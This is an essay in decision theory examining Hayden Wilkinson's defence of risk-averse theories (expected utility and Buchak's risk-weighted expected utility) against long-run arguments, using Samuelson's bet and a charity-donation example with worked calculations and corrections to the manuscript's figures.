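# Can risk aversion survive the long run? Hayden Wilkinson's defence of risk-averse decision theories

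## A bet refused once and accepted a hundred times

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she does not know what her options will lead to. The simplest rule is to rank options by expected value, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An agent who goes by expected value alone is risk-neutral. Most people are at least somewhat risk-averse. They prefer the option with less spread-out outcomes when two options have equal expected value, and they will often give up some expected value for safety. Several decision theories allow for this. Critics of those theories have raised a family of objections called long-run arguments. Roughly, they argue that because everyone makes many risky choices over a lifetime, an agent who follows a risk-averse theory ends up choosing almost exactly as a risk-neutral agent would, so the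 theory makes almost no practical difference. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends risk-averse theories against these arguments in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* (2022).

The debate goes back to a lunchtime conversation that the economist Paul Samuelson reported in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). He had offered some colleagues a bet on a coin toss in which they would win $200 if the side they picked came up and lose $100 if it didn't. One turned the bet down because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would accept if Samuelson let him make a hundred such bets.

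One bet has an expected value of $50 (half of $200 minus half of $100), so a hundred have an expected value of $5,000. Losing all hundred tosses would cost a man $10,000, but he loses money overall only if he wins 33 or fewer. H. Orri Stefánsson (2018), in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, puts the chance of an overall loss at 1 in 2,300, or about 0.04%.

Most people see nothing odd in the colleague's two answers, but Samuelson thought they rested on a fallacy, given that the colleague accepted expected utility (EU) theory. On that theory, each outcome has a utility, a number that rises with the outcome's value but not necessarily in proportion to it, and the agent ranks options by the probability-weighted average of their utilities. An agent is risk-averse when her utility function is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Johanna Thoma (2019), in *Risk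 Aversion and the Long Run*, gives the example of someone who owns $100 and whose utility is the square root of her wealth. She refuses the bet because it would leave her with either nothing or $300, an expected utility of half of √300, or about 8.66, whereas keeping her $100 gives her a utility of 10.

Samuelson proved that if an EU maximiser would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series, he must refuse the whole series too. Whatever he has won or lost in the first 99 bets, he would rather not take another, so he prefers 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none. The condition about wealth matters, as Samuelson himself warned, because someone who would accept the single bet once he was richer may well have reason to accept a long series now.

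If the condition holds, the utility function must bend very sharply. To refuse at one level of wealth, the agent must value the next $200 no more than the last $100, and if he refuses at every level, each further $200 of wealth at least halves what a dollar is worth to him. Thoma calculates that a dollar gained when he is $2,000 richer can add at most 0.2% of the utility of a dollar at the lowest outcome of the original bet. This explains why he would refuse the series despite its large possible winnings, but it fits poorly with a professor who is only a little cautious about coin tosses.

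This may show that it was irrational to refuse the single bet, or that EU theory has misunderstood caution. Stefánsson identifies the premise of the backward reasoning on which the choice depends: if, for every way the first 99 tosses might go, you would then prefer not to add a hundredth, you should prefer the package of 99 to the package of 100. But a risk-averse person may care about how the whole package's possible results are distributed, and a bet that is unattractive once the other results are settled can still improve the package while they are all open. Anyone who thinks this concern is rational already has grounds to reject the premise.

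### Buchak's alternative

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) theory, which she set out in the book *Risk and Rationality* (2013), is the most discussed theory that does without it. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, motivates it with two people who both prefer a sure $50 to a coin flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would get as much out of the second $50 as the first, but he would rather be sure of something than risk ending up with nothing. An EU theorist has to give both of them a concave utility function. Buchak thinks this is right about Alice and wrong about Bob, whose caution concerns the gamble as a whole and not the worth of the money. (Economists still argue over the point: Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, deny that EU theory ties risk aversion to diminishing marginal utility in the first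 place.)

Her other main example is a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Many of them also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. If the utility of $0 is zero, the first preference requires 0.10 times the utility of $5 million to be greater than 0.11 times the utility of $1 million, and the second requires the reverse.

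REU theory makes room for Bob and for Allais's choosers by adding a third ingredient to utilities and probabilities. List the possible utilities of an option L from worst to best, u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, and let pⱼ be the probability of getting at least uⱼ. Then

REU(L) = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The agent starts from the worst outcome, which is guaranteed as a minimum, and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting that improvement. The risk function r never decreases, and has r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, as with Buchak's standard example r(p) = p² in *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), unlikely improvements count for less than their probability and the agent is risk-averse, even if her utility function is a straight line. This example also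 produces the Allais preferences if $5 million is worth twice as much to the agent as $1 million. The sure million then beats the gamble by 1 to 0.9901, and the 10% chance of $5 million beats the 11% chance of $1 million by 0.02 to 0.0121.

If Samuelson's colleague has a linear utility function, so that each extra dollar adds the same utility, and r(p) = p², he refuses a single bet. Its worst outcome is −$100, and he has a ½ chance of doing $300 better. That chance gets a weight of ¼, so the REU is −100 + 300 × 1/4 = −$25. Two bets can leave him at −$200, +$100 or +$400. He gets at least $100 with probability ¾ and $400 with probability ¼, so the REU is −200 + 300 × 9/16 + 300 × 1/16 = −$12.50. He still refuses, as the real colleague did when the question of two tosses came up. With three bets the REU is −300 + 300 × (49/64 + 16/64 + 1/64) = $9.375, and he accepts.

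| Number of bets | Expected value | REU with r(p) = p² | REU per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$25 | −$25 |
| 2 | $100 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 |
| 3 | $150 | $9.375 | $3.125 |
| 10 | $500 | $235.70 | $23.57 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $4,154.77 | $41.55 |
| 1,000 | $50,000 | about $47,324 | $47.32 |

(Thoma's manuscript prints $4,004.56 for the hundred bets. The formula gives $4,154.77, and nothing in her argument turns on the difference.)

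With r(p) = p² and linear utility, the REU of a gamble equals the expected value of the worse of two independent plays of it, because the chance that both plays reach a given amount is the square of the chance that one does. The penalty for risk is therefore the gap between the expected value of one play and that of the worse of two. For a long series of n bets, taken as a single gamble, the penalty is about $85 × √n, while the expected value is $50 × n. The last column climbs towards $50 because the penalty grows more slowly than the expected value. Buchak proved more generally that as the number of repetitions of a gamble goes to infinity, the average REU per repetition approaches the gamble's expected utility.

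So REU theory seems to vindicate the colleague completely. He can rationally refuse one bet and accept a hundred without having a bizarre attitude to his next $2,000.

### A life as one long series

Thoma uses the same arithmetic against the theory. Hardly anyone is offered a hundred bets at once, but everyone is offered that many over time. In Thoma's everyday examples, a commuter can cycle to work, which always takes the same time, or take a train that may make her late or leave her time for a coffee. She can eat lunch at a place that is reliably bland or at one that is either great or unpleasant. She makes these choices every week for years, so she does face the compound gamble, one bet at a time.

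Whether that matters depends on how much of her future she should consider in today's decision. Thoma adopts a standard commitment from the older literature on EU theory. Nobody can deliberate about everything at once, so people reason about "small-world" problems that leave most things out. The philosopher James Joyce held that such reasoning is rational only to the extent that the agent is justified in believing she would reach the same decision in the "grand-world" problem, which includes everything relevant to her. Thoma extends the idea to choices over time, so that the grand-world problem contains every choice the agent will make in her life. Refusing one bet is then rational only if it would still seem right when considered together with all her other choices.

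The agent also needs a way to act on that view. Thoma assumes resolute choice, on which the agent first picks the plan whose overall prospects she likes best and then follows it, even if she would prefer otherwise when she looks at a single step alone. A resolute colleague who faces Samuelson's bet on a hundred consecutive days accepts it every day. This assumption is controversial because it can require an agent to act against her present preferences. Thoma's defence is partly ad hominem, since several opponents of EU theory already rely on resolute choice. Under the best-known rival, sophisticated choice, the agent predicts her own later choices and does what is best now given that prediction. The colleague would then refuse all hundred bets and forgo an almost certain gain. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, leaves both rules open and thinks resolute choice fits best with a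 view of the agent as a single being extended through time.

Together, these points make it hard to justify refusing the small bet. For an REU maximiser, any risky choice can affect the worth of any other, even when the two are independent in every ordinary sense. Suppose the commute and the lunch each have the same stakes as Samuelson's bet. An agent with r(p) = p² who plans two commutes together will cycle both times. If she plans three together, she will take the train each time. If she plans two commutes and a lunch together, she will take the train both times and eat at the risky restaurant. As her planning horizon lengthens, her choices move closer to those of an EU maximiser, who is risk-neutral when utility is linear.

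The weakest step is the move from many repetitions of one gamble to the varied gambles that make up a life. Buchak's theorem covers repetitions, and for the rest Thoma says "we can speculate". She argues in support that a typical day or month is itself a compound gamble, which the agent then repeats. Wilkinson later supplied theorems for both kinds of series. Thoma also confines her conclusion to small stakes. Even so, the result is awkward for Buchak, because caution about small, ordinary risks is much of what her theory was supposed to make sense of. The colleague looks confused after all, and Thoma remarks that he was probably already taking worse gambles every day by keeping some of his retirement savings in stocks.

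A defender of REU theory could drop one of the assumptions, saying that rationality does not settle how much of the future an agent should consider, or that agents need not be resolute. Thoma replies that the theory then gives hardly any guidance. The same person with the same risk function may accept all hundred bets, refuse them all, or accept only some, depending on how she groups them. Someone with a very cautious risk function may accept a bet that a bolder person refuses, if the cautious person is considering her whole life and the bolder one only this afternoon. Buchak meant the risk function to represent a stable trait, a person's balance of prudence and daring, and it is hard to find such a trait in behaviour that shifts with the framing. The defender therefore faces a dilemma, because REU theory nearly coincides with its rival for small stakes if the rules about framing and planning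 are strict, and permits almost anything if they are loose. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) raised a related worry in *Risk writ large*, where they argued that Buchak's model comes out risk-seeking on one natural grand-world description of the Allais gambles.

The dilemma is less damaging than it looks if REU theory, under strict rules, still gives distinctive verdicts on choices that are not small. Thoma's argument does not show whether it does.

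### Four hundred lives for certain

Risk aversion about money can be explained by the fact that a second million is worth less to most people than the first. That explanation is often unavailable in ethics, because the thousandth life saved matters as much as the first. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Michael Zhao (2021) gives a long-run argument about moral choices where it is unavailable. Suppose a deadly disease has infected 1,000 people in a city, and an official must choose between two responses. The risky one has a 50% chance of saving all 1,000 and a 50% chance of saving nobody, while the safe one is certain to save exactly 400. The risky response saves more lives in expectation (500), yet many people would choose the safe one, and Zhao grants that this seems permissible.

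Zhao is not convinced by the obvious reply that more people would live if every official in such a position took the risk. Few officials will face this decision twice, and even after a hundred independent repetitions there is a 2.8% chance that the risky response has saved no more people than the safe one. Telling a risk-averse person that 2.8% is small begs the question, because she and the risk-neutral person disagree about how much weight to give unlikely bad outcomes.

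Zhao's own version therefore concerns what the agent herself prefers, and it doesn't require the same bet to be repeated. It covers a long series of decisions, each between a riskier option with higher expected value and a safer one with lower. Zhao claims that a rational agent will prefer always taking the higher expected value to always taking the lower, provided she is not extraordinarily risk-averse and the series meets two conditions. The risks must be independent of one another, because if one coin toss settled every case, the series would be as risky as a single bet with larger stakes. The series must also be "well-behaved", which chiefly means that no single decision has stakes so large that they swamp all the rest. The reasoning is the same as for the table above. When the lotteries are alike, the expected total grows in proportion to their number, while the spread grows only in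 proportion to the square root of that number.

Zhao argues within EU theory but doesn't contradict Samuelson, because Zhao excludes "extraordinarily risk-averse" agents, whose utility plunges exponentially, or faster, as outcomes get worse. Someone who would refuse Samuelson's bet at every level of wealth, however low, is such an agent, since each $200 she loses must at least double what a dollar is worth to her. To show how odd these agents are, Zhao describes one who would rather lose $5 for certain than run a one-in-1,000 risk of losing $10. But the exclusion also covers agents with less steep exponential functions, who can look quite ordinary when the sums are small.

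Even if nearly everyone prefers the bold policy as a policy, the official faces only one epidemic, so it is unclear why she should judge her choice as part of a series. Zhao gives two reasons. The first again appeals to resolute choice. A person who prefers that she always maximise expected value, but plays safe each time, ends up with the series of safe choices she wanted to avoid. Zhao compares her to someone who wants to be healthy but skips every workout, and suggests that she fails to think of herself as one agent who persists through time.

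His other reason concerns everyone who makes such decisions, not only this official. If hundreds of disease agencies around the world each faced a choice of this sort, almost all of their officials would prefer that every agency take the option with the higher expected value. An official who plays safe anyway exempts herself from a rule she wants the others to follow, though her position is no different from theirs. This argument is a form of rule consequentialism, the view that one should follow the rule that would have the best results if generally followed. It is more demanding than resolute choice, because the official cannot control what the other agencies do and may still prefer to play safe whatever they do. But it has the advantage that it doesn't depend on how many choices she has left to make.

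Zhao concedes that resolute choice gives a person near the end of life no reason to maximise expected value, and that the argument does not apply either to a decision that far outweighs all the others. He still thinks that almost all agents should choose as if they were risk-neutral in almost all decisions, whatever they feel about risk.

Wilkinson argues that risk aversion can survive arguments of this kind. He first strengthens them with theorems of his own, then argues that the exceptions are so numerous and important that risk-averse theories still differ from risk neutrality in cases that matter.

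## A donation decision repeated many times

Wilkinson's main example is a choice between two ways of giving $50 to fight trachoma, an eye infection that causes blindness and is common among the world's poorest people. One charity performs surgery, and the donation is certain to cure one person. The other lobbies wealthy governments to pay for clean water and sanitation in poor countries, because poor sanitation spreads the infection. The lobbying will most likely achieve nothing, but it might win over a government and spare a large number of people. Simplified, the options are:

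- A: one person cured for certain.
- B: a 1/100 chance of 101 people cured, and otherwise nobody.

B has an expected value of 1.01 cures and A has an expected value of 1, so a risk-neutral donor chooses B. Many people would choose A. As in Zhao's epidemic, they can't justify this by saying that each additional person matters less, but both main risk-averse theories can support their choice. With the utility function √v, where v is the number of people cured, A has an expected utility of 1 and B has about 0.1. In REU theory with linear utility and r(p) = p², A scores 1 and B scores only 0.0101.

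Now suppose the donor faces this choice many times, each time with a different lobbying charity, so the results are independent. (Someone with a large sum to divide between the two kinds of charity in effect faces it many times at once.) If she is resolute, she compares a lifetime of choosing A with a lifetime of choosing B and follows the better plan. According to the long-run argument, that plan is B.

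The usual support for this is the law of large numbers. As the number of donations grows, the average number of cures per donation to B approaches 1.01 with probability 1. Wilkinson objects that this law is about averages and has no bearing on EU or REU by itself, so it does not show that a long series of B is as good as 1.01 certain cures per donation, which would beat A. The donor cares about the total, and the spread of possible totals widens as donations to B are repeated. After 10,000 donations to B, the expected total is 10,100 cures, with a standard deviation of about 1,005. A would have cured 10,000 people for certain. B's expected advantage of 100 cures is only about a tenth of the standard deviation, and there is still a 49% chance that B does worse. How much that chance should count against B depends on the donor's utility function or risk function.

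### Two theorems

To fill the gap, Wilkinson proves a result for each theory. Here L×n means n independent repetitions of an option L, and L is assumed to have a strictly higher expected value than another option M.

By Theorem 1, L×n always has a higher expected utility than M×n beyond some number of repetitions. This holds under EU theory for any increasing utility function whose absolute risk aversion either strictly rises or strictly falls as value increases. Absolute risk aversion measures how strongly an EU maximiser avoids a fixed gamble at a given level of value. It equals −u″(v)/u′(v), so for √v it is 1/(2v), which falls as v increases.

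Theorem 2 is the same claim about REU, for any continuous risk function. It is a rigorous version of the result Thoma relied on in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*.

Both proofs start from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how likely the average result of L×n is to be far from L's expected value. The probability that they differ by more than a small amount ε is at most L's variance divided by nε², which goes to zero for any ε as n grows. The proofs then replace L×n with a simpler gamble that is certainly no better. This gamble pays the worst total that L×n could produce with a tiny probability δ, and otherwise pays slightly less than the expected total. They also replace M×n with a gamble that is certainly no worse, which pays the best possible total with a tiny probability and otherwise slightly more than the expected total. If the replacement for L×n is still better than the replacement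 for M×n, then L×n must be better than M×n.

For REU theory with linear utility, the rest is easy. Every amount in the two stand-ins grows in proportion to n, so one can divide by n and look at the score per repetition. For L this is

worst outcome + r(1 − δ) × (expected value − ε − worst outcome).

As δ goes to zero, r(1 − δ) goes to 1 because r is continuous, and L's score approaches its expected value minus ε. M's score approaches its expected value plus ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, L scores higher than M.

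It matters here whether the risk function is continuous. A donor who judges every option by its worst outcome has a risk function that is 0 for every probability below 1 and then jumps to 1. However often she donates, the worst outcome of B is that nobody is cured, so she always chooses A. Wilkinson notes that Buchak does not rule out discontinuous risk functions, and that if they are allowed, REU theory differs from risk neutrality in many more cases.

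The proof of Theorem 1 has a gap at the same stage. With a curved utility function, one can't divide by n. Wilkinson argues that as δ and ε shrink, the difference in expected utility approaches the difference between the utilities of the two expected totals, which is positive. But this positive difference may shrink as n grows, possibly faster than the chance of a bad result.

This happens with u(v) = −e^(−v) − e^(−2v). Its absolute risk aversion is (1 + 4e^(−v))/(1 + 2e^(−v)), which falls strictly from 2 towards 1 as v rises, so the theorem should apply. The expected utility of n donations to A is −e^(−n) − e^(−2n), which rises towards zero, the function's upper limit. With B, the probability that nobody is cured is 0.99ⁿ, and that outcome has a utility of −2, so the expected utility is about −2 × 0.99ⁿ. This rises towards zero far more slowly, because e^(−n) is roughly 0.37ⁿ. A therefore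 has a higher expected utility than B for every n, although B has the higher expected value. Theorem 1 is thus false as stated, and so is Wilkinson's extension of Theorem 2 to curved utility functions, which makes the same claim when r(p) = p.

The theorem needs a stronger condition, and economists had already looked for one. Ross's *Adding Risks* (1999) showed that accepting a long series of good bets that are individually unattractive is consistent with EU theory and quite common. Zhao's exclusion of agents whose utility falls exponentially comes from Ross, and it rules out the counterexample. But it was designed for choosing between a series of bets and the status quo, and it isn't enough for choosing between A and B. A utility function that is linear for losses and equal to 1 − e^(−v) for gains meets this condition, but a donor who has it will prefer A at every n, because neither charity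 can produce a loss and so only the function's values for gains matter.

*The assessment of large compounds of independent gambles* (Hellwig 1995) gives a condition that is sufficient for two repeated options. Absolute risk aversion must go to zero both as wealth becomes unboundedly large and as it becomes unboundedly negative. In the counterexample, absolute risk aversion levels off at 1 at one end and 2 at the other. The square root and the logarithmic function ln(v + 1) both meet the condition for large wealth. The condition for negative wealth doesn't matter for this donor, who can't cure fewer than zero people.

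Whether absolute risk aversion rises or falls is therefore the wrong thing to look at. Economists usually assume that it falls with wealth, and Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, finds that people who fit this assumption can like a series less as it gets longer. Someone whose utility is −1/W, where W is her wealth in dollars, will accept one of Samuelson's coin tosses if she owns at least $401, but she needs $1,103 before she will accept eleven. (The calculation leaves out series that could take everything she has, which limits how long a poor person's series can be.)

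### Ties and constant risk aversion

The long-run argument therefore rests on a sound theorem for REU theory and, once repaired, for EU theory. But Wilkinson finds choices that the results do not cover.

Both theorems require a strict difference in expected value. Suppose the alternative to A is C, a coin flip between curing two people and curing nobody. Both have an expected value of 1, so a risk-neutral donor is indifferent. A donor with a concave utility function prefers A however many times the choice is repeated, because n certain cures always have more utility for her than a gamble that averages n. A donor who follows REU theory with a convex risk function also always prefers A. With r(p) = p², a single C is worth 0.5 certain cures, and a hundred are worth 94.4. The shortfall per donation drops from 0.5 to less than 0.06, which is the convergence the theorem describes, but the total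 shortfall grows from 0.5 to 5.6, so A still ranks above C.

This exception holds but is modest. Exact ties are rare outside invented cases, and a donor who always takes the safer of two tied options gives up no expected value. A defender of risk neutrality could accept that much caution as a way of breaking ties.

Exponential utility functions, u(v) = 1 − e^(−cv), make a bigger difference. A larger c means more caution, and absolute risk aversion is the same at every level of value. Samuelson's result covers these functions, so if option A is better than option B for a single donation, it is also better for a series of any length. This is because curing x people and then y more multiplies e^(−cx) by e^(−cy), so whatever earlier donations have achieved scales the prospects of both options by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking.

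This can happen even if the donor does not seem very cautious. With c = 0.0002, she already prefers A to B, and so will always prefer it. But she values a coin flip between curing ten people and curing nobody at 4.9975 certain cures, so she is practically risk-neutral in small decisions unless the options are almost tied. Zhao's exclusion of extraordinarily risk-averse agents still applies to her.

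### How many donations it takes

Wilkinson then turns to donors to whom the theorems do apply. A limit theorem guarantees that the theories agree after some finite number of repetitions, but it doesn't give the number, and a person makes only a limited number of decisions in a lifetime. For any pair of options on which the theories can disagree, and any length of life, there is some utility function or risk function for which that life is too short for the theories to agree. Wilkinson gives a set of thresholds for A and B that show how extreme the function has to be. The figures for EU theory are right, but the manuscript's figures for REU theory do not follow from the REU formula.

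| Donor's attitude | Donations before B wins, in the manuscript | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| EU, u(v) = √v | 2,540 | about 2,540 |
| EU, u(v) = ln(v + 1) | 5,060 | about 5,060 |
| REU, r(p) = p² | 11 | about 321,000 |
| REU, r(p) = p⁴ | 55 | about 1.07 million |
| REU, r(p) = p⁵ | well over 1,000 | about 1.36 million |

One can see without much calculation that 11 is too low. Eleven donations to A cure eleven people. Eleven donations to B have a 90% chance of curing nobody, and a donor who is supposed to be risk-averse would hardly prefer them. For the exact figure, recall that with r(p) = p² and linear utility the REU of a gamble is the expected value of the worse of two independent plays. So

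REU(B×n) = 101 × E[min(X, X′)],

where X and X′ are the numbers of successful donations in two independent series of n, each donation having a 1/100 chance of success. For n = 11 this comes to about 1.1, against 11 for A. For n = 10,000, where the manuscript gives approximately 10,100, it comes to about 9,530, against 10,000 for A.

For long series, the penalty for risk is about 5.67 × √n cures, while B's advantage in expected value is 0.01 × n. The two are equal when √n is about 567, or n ≈ 321,000. With r(p) = p⁴ or p⁵, the REU is the expected value of the worst of four or five plays, so the penalty is larger and the threshold higher. Mixing the two charities doesn't help the donor with r(p) = p², because the penalty and the advantage both depend on the number of donations to B, and the penalty is larger until that number reaches about 321,000.

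EU theory gives much lower thresholds because, although the spread of the total still grows with n, the donor becomes less sensitive to it as the number of people cured goes up. With √v these effects nearly cancel out, so the penalty for the whole series stays at roughly 25 cures however long the series is. With ln(v + 1) it stays at roughly 50. B's advantage of 0.01 cures per donation adds up to 25 after about 2,500 donations and to 50 after about 5,000. The donor can switch to B while it is still risky, since after 2,540 donations B is slightly more likely than not to have cured fewer people than A.

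At $50 per donation, the thresholds for EU theory correspond to about $127,000 and $253,000, which a well-paid and generous person might give over a lifetime. The lowest threshold for REU theory corresponds to about $16 million, and someone who gave $50 every day would need 880 years to reach it. A large foundation has that much money, but it would also have to find 321,000 lobbying campaigns whose results were independent of one another.

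The correction helps Wilkinson's conclusion. On the manuscript's figures, a donor with Buchak's standard risk function makes the same choice as a risk-neutral donor after fewer than a dozen donations, so REU theory's recommendation stays different in this case only if her attitude to risk is more extreme. On the corrected figures, she can choose the surgery every time for as long as she lives, provided these donations are the only risky choices she considers.

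But the numbers also depend on the example. A and B are very nearly tied, and a near-tie takes many donations to resolve. If B cured 200 people instead of 101, the donor with r(p) = p² would switch to it after about 110 donations. For options that are already close, halving the gap in expected value doubles the threshold in EU theory and quadruples it in REU theory. So however long a life is, the theories will disagree about some pairs of options, but they may agree quite soon when the riskier option is much better in expectation.

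### Stronger risk attitudes

A critic might grant all these exceptions and still object that they miss the point of risk-averse theories. People find these theories attractive because they fit intuitions about ordinary cases, such as that of the donor who would rather be sure of curing someone. If a moderately risk-averse donor with many donations ahead of her must still choose the lobbying charity, the theories no longer support that intuition.

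Wilkinson replies that they can support it if the donor has a stronger attitude to risk, and that such an attitude is not so extreme. Real people make each decision as part of a long series. Anyone who is mildly cautious in each decision, despite knowing about all the others, must have an attitude strong enough to withstand repetition. We call r(p) = p² moderate because of how it treats a gamble on its own, which may be the wrong way to judge it.

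The difficulty is that a person has the same utility function or risk function in all her choices, including the occasional very large one. An attitude strong enough to produce mild caution over thousands of small donations may produce extreme caution in a single high-stakes decision. The well-known calibration theorem in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Rabin 1997) shows that in EU theory, with any concave utility function, even very slight risk aversion over modest stakes implies an absurd degree of risk aversion over large ones.

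Suppose that the donor wants to go on choosing A through 10,000 donations. The function u(v) = −1/(v + 1) allows this, since it moves the threshold to about 10,100. But a donor with this function would rather cure two people for certain than toss a coin to decide whether a billion people are cured or nobody is. The exponential donor with c = 0.0002, whose choices seemed reasonable when only ten people were at stake, would rather cure 3,500 for certain than take the same coin toss. Few people would call either donor's risk aversion mild. Both results keep Wilkinson's simplifying assumption that there are no other sources of value in the world.

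REU theory does better here. The donor with r(p) = p² chooses A for hundreds of thousands of donations, and she values the coin toss for a billion cures the same as 250 million certain cures, which is cautious but not bizarre. Her risk function gives a ½ chance a weight of ¼ whether the prize is ten cures or a billion. She would need to be more risk-averse only if B, the risky charity, were clearly better. If B cured 200 people, a donor would need a risk function of about r(p) = p¹⁶ to choose A throughout a series of 1,000 donations. That donor would also choose to cure 450 people for certain over a single 95% chance of curing 1,000.

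## Decisions made once, or near the end of a life

People choose a first career only once, and Wilkinson points out that some of the most important moral decisions also come up only once. Harry Truman had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons against Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the philanthropist Katharine McCormick whether to fund the development of the contraceptive pill, and Norman Borlaug whether to spend his time breeding new kinds of wheat. Theorems 1 and 2 don't cover choices like these, because they concern repetitions of the same two options, as when a donor chooses between A and B thousands of times.

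A long-run argument may still cover these decisions if what matters is the agent's total risk over her life. Two more of Wilkinson's theorems support Thoma's speculation that varied gambles have the same effect as repeated ones. Suppose that L has a higher expected value than M, and that the agent will take the same series of independent later risks whichever she chooses. Each later risk has some variance, and none of the variances exceeds a fixed limit. By Theorem 3, if the series is long enough, L followed by the series has a higher expected utility than M followed by the series. This is meant to hold for the same utility functions as Theorem 1. Theorem 4 is the matching claim about REU, for any continuous risk function.

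In REU theory, unrelated later risks can affect a choice made now because the standard deviations of independent risks do not simply add up. One donation to B has a standard deviation of about 10 cures. If the donor runs no other risk, all of that counts against B. If her later choices already have a combined standard deviation of 1,000 cures, B raises the figure only to 1,000.05. In that case, a donor with r(p) = p² and linear utility subtracts about 0.56 times the standard deviation from the expected total, so B's riskiness lowers its value to her by about 0.03 cures, compared with one cure if B were her only risk.

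That is still more than B's advantage of 0.01 in expected value. If each of her later choices were C, the even chance of two cures or none, she would need about 8.1 million of them ahead of her to prefer B today. At ten a day, they would take more than 2,200 years. She would need fewer if the risks were larger, about 81,000 if each later choice were an even chance of 20 cures or none.

A donor with the utility function √v needs only about 2,500 later choices of C, for a different reason. Each choice of C brings one cure on average, and as the cures accumulate they move her to a part of her utility function that is nearly straight. 2,500 guaranteed cures would affect her in much the same way, but would have no effect on the donor with r(p) = p², who responds only to the spread.

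Both theorems need repair, because they require each later risk to have some variance but allow the variances to shrink towards zero. Suppose the first later risk is an even chance of gaining or losing 0.05 units of value, and each one after that is half the size of the one before, so the i-th is plus or minus 0.1 × 2^(−i). Together they can never change the total by more than 0.1. With r(p) = p², A then scores at least 0.9 and B at most about 0.11, however long the series is. The proofs go wrong in moving from averages to totals. The law of large numbers keeps the average of n results within a small ε of its expected value, which keeps their total only within nε, but the proofs assume the total is within ε. The theorems therefore need to require that the variances do not shrink towards zero. Theorem 3 also fails for the utility function that refuted Theorem 1, which favours A however many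 coin tosses follow.

### How high the stakes must be

The theorems support Thoma's argument by extending it to choices that never recur. But they also show that the argument has a limit, because for any given series of later risks, a risk-averse agent can face a present choice with stakes so large that the later risks hardly matter.

Wilkinson makes this point without giving payoffs, but A and B can illustrate it if both are made a million times larger. The donor can then cure a million people for certain or take a 1/100 chance of curing 101 million. If 10,000 choices of C follow, the donor with r(p) = p² scores the safe option at about 1,010,000 and the risky one at about 20,000, although the risky one has the higher expected value by 10,000 cures. Together, the later coin tosses have a standard deviation of 100 cures, compared with about 10 million for the risky option. The number of tosses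 needed before she prefers the risky option grows with the square of the stakes, so it is now about 8 × 10¹⁸. For the donor with √v, it grows in proportion to the stakes, to about 2.5 billion.

Whether a choice is high stakes depends on the rest of the agent's life and on how close the options are. For an agent with r(p) = p², the table shows how large the standard deviation of her other unresolved risks must be before she takes the riskier option. These figures apply if those risks are independent of the choice and their total is roughly normally distributed.

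| Choice | Standard deviation needed |
|---|---|
| Samuelson's coin toss (win $200 or lose $100) | about $89 |
| Allais's gamble against a sure $1 million | about 9% of the worth of $1 million |
| B against A | about 2,850 cures |
| B against A, both a million times larger | about 2.85 billion cures |

The first row counts against using REU theory to vindicate Samuelson's colleague, since a professor with a pension fund has far more than $89 at risk. The second row is more surprising, because the choice involves millions of dollars. But on the utilities assumed earlier, the sure million is better by less than 1%, and the ordinary financial risks of a lifetime could easily reverse that ranking. The third and fourth rows favour Wilkinson. The risky charity is barely better than the safe one in expectation and its outcomes are far more spread out, so the donor's other risks must be very large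 before she chooses it.

Some of Wilkinson's historical examples are better than others. A president makes other decisions as big as going to war, and each adds to the spread against which he should judge the next. A philanthropist who stakes much of her fortune on one project is a clearer case.

This would not persuade Thoma, who thinks that agreement about small stakes is enough to show that REU theory "offers no real alternative" to EU theory. Wilkinson applies her remark to expected value theory and finds it implausible, especially in ethics. Nobody would reject utilitarianism just because it agrees with Kantianism about most everyday decisions. If two moral theories disagree about whether to start a war, their agreement about minor decisions matters little.

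This reply seems right about whether the theories differ. It also answers Thoma's worry that if people with different risk functions behaved alike, those functions would
 describe only preferences about hypothetical one-off choices, as she suspected. A few real choices are large enough to reveal a person's risk function. The reply helps less with the theory's original purpose of making sense of ordinary caution, because a theory that permits caution about wars and large bequests may still offer no defence of refusing a $100 bet.

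Pointing out that a decision is rare in one person's life also doesn't answer Zhao's argument about what officials should want all officials to do. Each philanthropist may make only one enormous gift, but there are many philanthropists. If their projects succeed or fail independently, and no single gift is far larger than the rest, nearly all of them may prefer a world in which everyone gives to the project with the highest expected value. Wilkinson's theorems concern the choices of a single agent, so this argument needs a separate reply.

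### Choosing without a lifelong plan

All of this assumes resolute choice. Wilkinson observes that its defenders tend to compare it with other rules in isolation. If resolute choice would force us to give up risk-averse theories, then any reason to accept those theories is also a reason to doubt resolute choice. He therefore considers two alternatives.

Under sophisticated choice, the agent predicts her later choices by working backwards from the last one. For example, the donor with r(p) = p² might face a choice between A and B a known number of times. In the last decision, she compares the two alone and chooses A. In the decision before that, she knows that she will choose A next time. This adds one certain cure to both options and doesn't change their ranking, so she chooses A again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier decision, so she never gives to B, even if she will make a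 billion donations.

Theorem 4 does not apply to the donor because her later choices carry no risk. Wilkinson gets a different result by replacing A with A′, a 90% chance of curing one person. She still chooses A′ in the last decision, where it scores 0.81 against B's 0.01. But each later choice of A′ adds a little spread to her prospects, and if enough of them lie ahead, she prefers B, as a risk-neutral donor would. So sophisticated choice does not always protect risk aversion from the long-run argument, which depends less on resolute choice than it seemed to.

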